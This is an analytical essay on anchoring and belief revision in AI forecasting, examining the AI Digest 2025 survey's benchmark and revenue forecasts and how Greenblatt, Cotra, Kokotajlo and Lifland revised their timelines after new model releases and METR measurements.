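A forecaster who revises too little may be underrating the evidence, or may be staying close to a number just because it came first. Psychologists call it anchoring when a starting number influences an estimate more than the information it carries justifies. The number might be the forecaster's own last log entry or the current record printed next to a survey question.

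Forecasters are often right to start from the current value. If the best score on a benchmark is 55% today, the best score by December can't be lower, and last year's growth is a reasonable guide to how much higher it will be. A forecaster who adds a year's growth to 55% isn't anchored, even if the forecast turns out too low. Anchoring means that an uninformative number shown in the same place would have changed the forecast.

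A small revision doesn't show anchoring either, because underrating the evidence can produce the same log entry. In the six-hour example, a forecaster who stops at 40% instead of 52% may be underrating the evidence, like the people in Edwards's poker-chip experiment, and would have stopped there even if they had never written down the 30%. Or the forecaster may have judged the evidence correctly but stayed too close to 30% because they saw the old entry. An entry left at 30% may not reflect a judgement at all, unless the forecaster re-entered it.

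To test for anchoring, a researcher has to assign the starting numbers at random, so that people who see a high number don't differ systematically from people who see a low one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used a wheel of fortune to give one group of participants the number 10 and another group 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than their number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the first group and 45% in the second. This 20-point difference was 36% of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary starting numbers. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

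Anchoring of this kind has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a later version of the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. In one question, some people read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, before estimating the distance. The effect appeared on all four questions and was larger than in the original. Since both statements are true, some people may have reasonably taken them as hints. Numbers that people just happen to see seem to have much less influence. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no good evidence that such numbers shift price estimates.

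Anchoring on one's own earlier forecasts is harder to study because nobody assigns those forecasts at random. Someone who says 30% in June and 33% in September may be anchored, or may have learned little in between. A researcher could show a random half of a panel their previous answers before asking for new ones, then compare the two halves. A forecaster working alone can guard against anchoring by writing down the new probability before looking up the old one.

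### The AI Digest survey

The main case on AI is the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, in which people registered their expectations for 2025 in advance. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, made the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with both groups and described the respondents as fairly junior. While 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less.

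Respondents could skip any question. Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software issues from GitHub
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions
- OSWorld, about 370 everyday computer tasks
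- FrontierMath, several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems

Four more were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The last two were about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue times twelve) and the share of Americans who would tell Gallup pollsters that computers or advancing technology were the country's most important problem.

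Next to each benchmark question, respondents could see the best AI scores at the time and some information about human performance. The best AI score was 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. AI Digest then updated the displayed figures.

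### Forecasts before and after o3

Binksmith and colleagues found that people who answered after the o3 announcement generally gave higher forecasts. The difference was clearest on FrontierMath, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it, or roughly 11% and 51%. Before the end of 2024, o3 had already scored more than double the pre-announcement median forecast for the end of 2025.

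The two medians come from different people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. Epoch AI attributes the later group's overshoot to slight "overupdating", but most of these respondents left no earlier forecast, so nobody can measure how far they revised. The later group may also have been more optimistic to begin with. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which may have led some of their followers to join.

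Even with the same people in both groups, we couldn't separate anchoring from learning here. The o3 announcement was strong evidence that AI's mathematical ability was improving fast, and it also led AI Digest to show a score twelve times as high next to the question. Respondents could have raised their forecasts because they sensibly took the news into account or because they anchored on the new score. AI Digest could have separated these effects by telling every later respondent about o3 and randomly choosing which score to show beside the answer box.

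The median forecast rose by about 40 points while the displayed figure rose by 22, which suggests that more than anchoring was involved. In the wheel of fortune experiment, by comparison, estimates moved only about a third as far as the starting number. The earlier median was about five times the displayed score and the later one only about twice. That doesn't fit the explanation that respondents multiplied the displayed figure by a growth factor, which could turn a small difference between baselines into a large one.

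The new FrontierMath figure was also too high. It came from OpenAI's internal testing, and Binksmith and colleagues marked it as unconfirmed because they were unsure what the run had cost. The final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 scored at best about 18.7%. If the later respondents had seen 18.7% and still expected a rise of about 27 points, their median would have been around 46%, halving the overshoot.

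The o3 announcement also complicates comparisons between forecasters, because a single ranking reflects both their skill and the date they submitted their forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st of 413 overall but eighth among the 138 who had forecast before the announcement.

### How much of the change forecasters predicted

If people stay too close to the displayed figure, their forecasts should cover only part of the distance to the outcome. That distance is easy to measure:

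> share of change predicted = (median forecast − displayed figure) / (outcome − displayed figure)

A share of 1 means the median forecast was exactly right, and a share below 1 means respondents expected too little change. The table uses the figures displayed before o3 and the medians across all respondents.

| Question | Displayed figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
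| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Revenue of three labs | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

Five of the seven shares are below 1. The nearly perfect 0.98 for FrontierMath is partly luck, because it combines an early group that predicted about 0.2 of the change from the figure displayed at the time with a larger later group that predicted about 1.6. Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its 24.5% and 72.6% don't come from quite the same test.

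Anchoring would produce shares below 1, but so would anything else that made people expect too little change. On Cybench, some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard, and many wrote that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at breaking into systems attracts scrutiny. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters doubted that language models could handle images of a screen well enough. These people might have given the same low forecasts without seeing a baseline.

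The questions also all cover the same year, 2025. If AI companies made faster progress that year than a sensible person would have expected, even unbiased forecasters would have predicted too little change on most of the questions. Distinguishing this from anchoring would require forecasts from slow years, when anchored forecasters would still predict too little change but unbiased ones would predict too much.

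It is also unclear which number respondents would have anchored on. Those who read the RE-Bench page saw that the best AI score was about 0.6, the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22, and the maximum was probably around 2. The median forecast of 1.1 is closer to 1.22 than to 0.6. On OSWorld, students had completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the median forecast of 60% is again closer to the human figure. Anchoring would have raised these forecasts if respondents were drawn to the human scores and lowered them if they were drawn to the AI scores.

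SWE-bench Verified is the main reason not to treat anchoring as a general rule for benchmarks. Both baselines, 55% and 71.7%, were below the outcome, so a pull toward either should have made the forecasts too low, but the median forecast of 88% was about seven points too high. Measured from 71.7%, respondents predicted 1.8 times the actual change. Their reasons had little to do with the displayed figure. Some argued that companies train their models to do well on this test, others that scores climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. These were good arguments, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. But 88% was ambitious, because all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

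The displayed figure may still have lowered some individuals' forecasts on this question, though not enough to outweigh everyone else's optimism. Epoch AI noticed that some people with lower forecasts were reasoning from 55%, probably because they had answered before AI Digest updated the page. The updated figure, 71.7%, was also a poor baseline. Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count that score because they understood it as the best of five attempts, while the question allowed only one. By their count, the best eligible score at the end of December was 62%.

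Forecasts of public concern about technology are even stronger evidence against a general rule. Respondents saw that the percentage of Americans naming technology was around or below half a percent, and the median forecast was that it would more than quadruple, but it hardly rose. The share of 8.9 looks large partly because the actual change was so small, and Epoch AI suspects that people just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

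The questions on OpenAI's danger ratings don't have a numerical baseline, so they can't be in the table. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity would reach "medium" and a 65% chance that its rating for model autonomy would, and both did. The median chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to "high" was 30%, but Epoch AI counts that as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had expected that this question couldn't be resolved, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. OpenAI dropped the fourth rating, for persuasion.

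### The outdated revenue figure

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The figures displayed beside the question totaled $4.7 billion: $3.6 billion for OpenAI, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. But OpenAI's figure was from August 2024, and its revenue had kept growing. Epoch AI puts the December figures at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together. *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), also from Epoch AI, gives nearly the same total for the two companies at the start of 2025, $6.5 billion, and $30 billion a year later.

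Epoch AI estimates the effect of a correct baseline by tripling $6.4 billion, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The result is $19.2 billion, compared with actual revenue of $30.4 billion. By that estimate, the correct baseline would have removed $3.2 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 22%. The median respondent may have expected slightly faster growth, since the median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the displayed $4.7 billion. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 gives about $21.8 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. In both cases, most of the error came from underestimating growth, because revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

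Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made this mistake herself. She entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and put revenue at around $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which did come to roughly $17 billion. She then concluded that she must have multiplied the baseline on the page by a growth factor, in which case the misreading made no difference. The same factor applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion. She reconstructed her reasoning a year later, so her account is open to the memory problems that Fischhoff and Beyth found, but it fits the other respondents' written reasons. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine mentioned annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year's total.

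A forecaster who multiplies an outdated figure by a growth rate is taking the figure at face value, which isn't anchoring in the strict sense. They would have given a better forecast if AI Digest had displayed an up-to-date number. It would be anchoring if respondents knew that $4.7 billion was out of date and still ended up too close to it. The survey doesn't test whether that happened.

The page also displayed a second figure that could have led people to $16 billion. OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, which implied a higher annualized figure by December. Someone who trusted that projection and added a few billion for growth and for the other two companies would have got close to the median without using the $4.7 billion figure. People forecasting later had newer figures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that a scenario published in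 April 2025 gave a figure of $18 billion for OpenAI alone, compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

Respondents were also overconfident in their revenue forecasts. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the 111 valid revenue ranges contained it. The figure was 70% on Cybench and between 86% and 87% on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, where respondents were slightly underconfident.

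Cybench had an outdated baseline too. AI Digest displayed 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large. Surveys that stay open for weeks will often have this problem when models come out this frequently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened in April 2026 with a baseline of 1.5 hours for METR's 80% time horizon. METR published a higher figure in May, while people were still answering. A log entry should include the baseline the forecaster used and its date, so that readers can tell whether an error came from the growth forecast or the starting number.

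### Short and long timelines scored about the same

AI Digest also asked respondents by what year they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them said 2030 or earlier. This half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, for example on FrontierMath, so one might expect the year's results to be closer to one group's forecasts.

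Forecasting accuracy did not differ detectably between people with dates up to 2030 and the rest. Epoch AI calculated average scores of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second on the five benchmark questions, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. Some of the two groups' errors may have offset each other across questions, since AI systems' results were below the median forecast on SWE-bench Verified and well above it on Cybench.

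AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' median date was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that such AI is on track for 2030. The qualifier is important because people with later dates were also about right on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress toward such AI.

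## Individual forecasters before and after model releases

Unlike most respondents to the AI Digest survey, a few well-known forecasters have published dated forecasts before and after new models came out. They include Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research; Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey; and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Their logs are less complete than the imagined July 2025 entry, but each has enough detail to examine whether the revision followed from what the forecaster had written beforehand.

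### Greenblatt before and after GPT-5

In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt made a median forecast of 2.75 hours for the model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks. He started from the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model, about 1.5 hours, and assumed that horizons were doubling every four months. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so the trend implied three hours. He lowered this slightly because of early reports about GPT-5 and a weaker result than he had expected from Claude Opus 4. He had originally forecast 3.5 hours because he misremembered o3's horizon as two hours, and he explained the correction in a note in the post.

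He also wrote down which results would change his forecast. A horizon above six hours, if other tests agreed, would mean that 2025 was a year of unusually fast progress, and he would expect the pace to continue. A result below the trend would be a strong argument against expecting a speed-up from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on programming tasks. He warned that this second case would be hard to recognise, because the difference between a two-hour and a three-hour horizon is hard to measure. He indicated the direction in which each result would change his credence in automated AI research, but not what that credence would then be.

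METR's figure was 137 minutes, below both his median of 165 and the trend's 180. In August, Redwood Research published his revised forecast. At the start of the year he had given about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and he now gave about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. The drop for 2029 implies that he thought the year's evidence was almost twice as likely if automation would not come by then as if it would. The passage of time explains little of that drop. Even if he had thought automation equally likely in every month up to 2029, the months to August without it would have lowered 25% only to about 22%.

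He revised his forecast partly because he had thought horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, and they hadn't come close. He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI systems that succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that level, and he gave this about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected the step from such systems to automated research engineering to take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research to take more time after that.

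Greenblatt's revision went in the direction his July entry implied, and if anything it came late. He had written in July that he might not have updated enough on what he had already seen that year, and a forecaster who expects to lower a credence should lower it immediately. A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, and suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. That is a fair reason to discount GPT-5's score, but most of Greenblatt's evidence was older than GPT-5.

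### The same forecast against a new measurement

In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes on its new task suite. Greenblatt's forecast of 165 minutes was 20% above METR's original figure and 23% below the new one. If METR had left out the runs that failed for spurious reasons, its original figure would have been 161 minutes, only 4 minutes below the forecast.

The first published figure is the fair one to score him against, because he based his forecast on o3's result from the same suite. A new suite can change o3's figure too, so 165 and 214 are on different scales. In effect, he forecast that GPT-5's horizon would be about 1.8 times o3's, and on the original suite it was about 1.5 times. Logging the ratio as well as the minutes makes a forecast easier to carry over to a new version of the test, although the new tasks may suit one model better than the other.

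The re-estimate complicates the conditional forecast more. GPT-5 was below the three-hour trend at 137 minutes but above it at 214, so someone who applied the July rule to the January figure would conclude that GPT-5 hadn't disappointed. But the new suite had also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time, so three hours was no longer the right comparison. The six-hour threshold avoided this problem because all the estimates were far below it. Forecasters who expect noisy measurements would benefit from setting thresholds far from the result they expect.

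The shorter doubling time also weakens the case for Greenblatt's August revision, though he couldn't have known this at the time. He had lowered his credence from 25% to 15% partly because horizons seemed to be growing only somewhat faster than before, and METR's first figures may have understated that growth. The right response is to add a log entry in January recording that the evidence has changed even though no new model has come out. Few forecasters add such entries, and a reader who sees only the later revision will probably attribute it to the latest model.

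### Greenblatt's reversal in 2026

In another forecast, published by Redwood Research in November 2025, Greenblatt expected that by early 2027 AI systems would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full working day for a skilled AI company engineer with little background on the task. A few months later he thought he had expected too little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026) gives his new probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 as a bit under 30%, up from around 15%. He made most of the change in February and refined it in March. A narration of the post (Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 6 April.

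Part of this near-doubling comes from a change of milestone. The 30% is for "parity", the point at which an AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps 26% in a footnote for full automation, the milestone in his earlier forecasts. Going from 15% to 26% implies a Bayes factor of about 2, which nearly cancels the factor of 1.9 in the other direction the previous August and left him, after fifteen months, within about a point of his first forecast.

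Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did better than Greenblatt had expected. He updated only a little at first, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations as well. He had also seen AI systems complete programming projects that would take a person months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The results of these tasks are easy to check, so an AI system can write tests and keep fixing its work until they pass. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times METR's figure. He now put the ratio at around twenty and said he had been wrong about this.

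He also included some evidence against the revision. AI systems still showed poor judgement on less clear-cut work, and he thought their judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to act on their own.

In his August post, Greenblatt had predicted that time horizons would double around every 170 days for the next two years, and he had thought 96 days unlikely. He now put the doubling time over 2025 at roughly three and a half months, or about 106 days, but this faster trend explains only part of his upward revision. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, a reader extrapolated the current trend and estimated that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029. That was only about six months earlier than in Greenblatt's August post, yet his median for full automation had moved about two years earlier, to early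 2031. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and an earlier start to horizons growing faster than exponentially. Most of the two-year shift therefore depends on his judgement about matters that remain uncertain given METR's scores.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* questioned the other main piece of evidence. The commenter argued that many of these huge tasks could probably be completed by a large team of people who each worked for only a few days, knew little about the whole project, and fixed one failing test at a time. This would mean the AI systems have horizons of days on these tasks rather than months or years. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that an AI system able to do a week's work as part of such a team might speed up research a great deal. The commenter still thought recent developments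 were evidence for shorter timelines and ended up with similar dates, so their disagreement over how to describe the evidence hardly affected their answers to the target question.

Greenblatt calls his numbers unstable. In the week before publishing, he had moved toward longer timelines just from thinking about the question. In the comments on the AI Futures update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and found he was near Lifland. He still gives exact percentages because he thinks rounding would make them slightly worse.

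A coherent forecaster can go from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. Starting at 25%, they have at most an 88% chance of ever falling to 15% (75/85), and from there at most a 58% chance of reaching 26% (15/26), so the whole swing can have a probability of up to 51%. The two revisions also add up to a movement (the sum of squared changes) of only 0.022, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.19.

### Cotra's forecasts of January 2026

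On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She added a few hours in case the faster recent pace was real.

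Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. On 20 February, METR put its horizon at 14.5 hours, according to akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a private log of AI news and its effect on the writer's predictions. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. The Effective Altruism Forum reposted the piece on 5 March under the title *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

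Opus 4.6's horizon was still below her 20th-percentile forecast for December, but it was surprisingly close with more than ten months left. Steady growth from Opus 4.5's horizon to her median would have given about 6.5 hours in early February, and METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice that.

In March METR corrected a problem in its statistical model, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. Cotra's post uses the lower figure, but the correction makes little difference to her argument. If the figure doubles every four months for another ten months, 14.5 hours becomes 82 and 12 hours becomes 68. The correction mattered more for people who had drawn conclusions from the shape of the curve. *AGI Progress Journal* had taken the February figures to show that the growth rate was increasing. The same entry also recorded a slight fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

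The confidence interval is a bigger problem than the correction. It ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. That range includes the 6.5 hours implied by Cotra's January median, so the score alone wasn't enough to show that her forecast was wrong. She acknowledged the noise and looked at the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She also cited the C compiler and similar projects.

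Her January range may have been too narrow even given what she knew then. If horizons had doubled every four months from Opus 4.5's release, they would have reached about 47 hours by the end of 2026. She knew that the recent pace might continue, but her 80th percentile was only 40 hours. To revise her forecast after the new model's release, she therefore only had to conclude that the faster of two trends she was already considering was the right one.

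On the target question, she gave a 10% chance in January that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, with no humans needed. She still gave 10% after Opus 4.6, although her forecast for the horizon had more than quadrupled. She said other forecasters had told her the 10% seemed a bit high, and that it now felt about right again. This suggests that her probability had fallen and then risen, but she never published the lower number, so nobody can measure either change. By early March, the 10% also covered a shorter period. If she had thought the chance was spread evenly over the year, it should have fallen to just under 9% by then without any news.

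Cotra reasonably revised her forecast on the evidence question much more than her forecast on the target question. She thinks full automation needs research judgement and creativity, and performance on METR's programming tasks is weak evidence of either. She did say she no longer knew of any solid trend that ruled out automation soon, which is a good reason to stop relying on the trend but doesn't by itself imply a much higher probability.

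### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest published records of the four. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates below are approximate because the text of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives only the size of the change: the medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

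| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both had made much larger revisions before. Kokotajlo went from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, and Lifland from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by the end of 2024. Lifland writes that he forgets exactly why he moved to 2038 in January 2024 and to 2035 later that year.

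In spring 2025, after METR had published its first chart of time horizons, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would change his median again. He said he would wait until the summer, because if the growth of horizons was already speeding up, it would be clear by then and his timelines would shorten. This was close to a conditional forecast, but he didn't say what growth rate would count as speeding up, or how much he would lengthen his timelines if it didn't happen.

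In August, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2029. It is hard to tell whether this followed from what he had said earlier. By Greenblatt's figures, horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Taken literally, Kokotajlo's earlier statement implied that this faster growth should shorten his timelines. But Greenblatt thought a single jump with o3 might explain the whole difference, and GPT-5 had come in below the four-month trend. Kokotajlo announced his new median the day after a conversation with Greenblatt and said he broadly agreed with him. If Kokotajlo had written in the spring that he was looking for a doubling time under, say, 120 days, readers could have checked whether his revision was consistent with that threshold.

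Lifland's timelines lengthened by four years between April and November, mostly for reasons other than benchmark scores. He says he moved his median to 2033 because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He says he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model, the AI Futures Model. Forecasters should revise a forecast when they find a mistake in their calculations, but such a revision isn't a reaction to news. The corrections do suggest that his April median was too precise given the errors in the model, though he had already set it later than the model's output to allow for unknown errors.

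Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. *AI 2027*, the scenario that both men helped write, described AI research becoming automated in 2027, and in early 2026 several newspapers reported that its authors had delayed their prediction. The newspapers were comparing new medians with the scenario's date, which the authors had considered the single most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median was already 2028. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years by January 2026.

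### Taking the April 2026 revision apart

In April 2026 both forecasters moved sharply earlier. For the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software, Kokotajlo went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gives several reasons but doesn't say how much each contributed:

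- The forecasters switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes, a faster trend and a lower requirement. Suppose the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the time and a working year is 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then about 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon about 10.4. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching the original three-year requirement takes 66 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months reduces this to 48, and lowering the requirement to one year reduces it to about 42. The faster trend therefore saves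 18 months and the lower requirement about 6. Applying the changes in the opposite order gives savings of about 16 and 9 months. The lower requirement accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the total reduction. It probably matters less in the group's actual model, where growth speeds up over time and the last doublings are quick.

A large part of the April revision seems to have come from measuring old models again, and results from the new models mainly confirmed that the faster trend was continuing. METR's switch to the new suite had cut its estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months), nearly the same change that Kokotajlo and Lifland made. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the project also cites the new models and its own further analysis.

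The lower requirement is harder to justify. Kokotajlo changed what a given score means after seeing the score, much like a forecaster who adjusts the likelihoods after seeing the result. He also used Opus 4.6 twice, to raise the trend and to lower the target. This is legitimate if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon would suggest, because its usefulness is then separate evidence about how long a horizon is needed. But if he was only impressed by abilities that METR had already measured, he counted the same evidence twice. One way to check is to ask whether he would have raised the requirement above three years if Opus 4.6 had scored the same but disappointed him in use.

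In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, readers also asked what would move the group next. One of the forecasters answered that clear faster-than-exponential growth in METR's horizons would shorten their timelines a lot, and that a solid trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, would be much better evidence than METR's trend. AI Futures Project then gave most weight to uplift in a later update, which also used AI companies' revenue and moved the group's timelines only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

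All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and already had views about the answer. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming those views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the results of a simple version before he set his uplift estimates.

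The same update changed the target question. The forecasts are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, and others hadn't thought much about it, so some of the difference between the old and new medians may come from the changed question.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project also uses its scenario as a log, comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In early 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and in its April update it put the pace of events at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. In a later update, the group put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of measures, and calculated that a 75% pace would mean arrival in mid-2027.

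Part of the rise comes from the group leaving old predictions out of its later assessment, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by then, but the best systems scored about 75% when GPT-5 came out. It is reasonable to drop a benchmark once models are close to the maximum score. But removing early misses raises the apparent pace even if nothing has sped up, so forecasters should publish the grade for the old set of predictions beside the new one.

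The project also records misses that make the scenario look worse. Its largest numerical error was about how important the public would consider AI. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors believe they would have heard if this had happened. A single figure for "pace" can't account for such events, because an event that hasn't happened may be late or may never happen.

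### Was the swing an overreaction?

Many other people moved in the same directions at about the same time. In an episode recorded on 29 January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described how people's timelines had shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models and then lengthened again in the second half of 2025. He later called the episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because opinion was already turning when it came out. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, Wiblin reported that his own timelines had since shortened by about a year.

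The argument that forecasters overreacted is that their views swung while AI progress was fairly steady. Wiblin's preferred measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. Its growth sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and then stayed at roughly the new pace. GPT-5 was on trend, though the public saw it as a flop. If the underlying rate barely changed, forecasters seem to have lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026 in response to a few weak and strong model releases. People in the card experiments also overreacted to weak evidence, and one model's score is usually weak evidence about a date years away.

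But a steady rate of progress can still give someone reason to revise a forecast if they expected the rate to change. Greenblatt thought in early 2025 that progress might soon become much faster, and in August it made sense for him to give that possibility less weight. By early 2026 he had seen several better-than-expected models in a row and some very large completed projects, so it made sense to give it more weight again. Wiblin had expected horizons to keep doubling every four months, so he didn't count that trend as an update. He updated on evidence he hadn't predicted, such as useful AI agents arriving about a year early and revenue growing faster than almost anyone had expected.

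The shift in the medians also overstates how much forecasters lengthened their timelines, because medians drift later as time passes without AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and up to about nine months of that could be drift. Lifland's largest changes came from fixing his model. METR's first measurements made progress in 2025 look slower than its later ones did, so part of the reversal came from a data correction that no forecaster could have anticipated.

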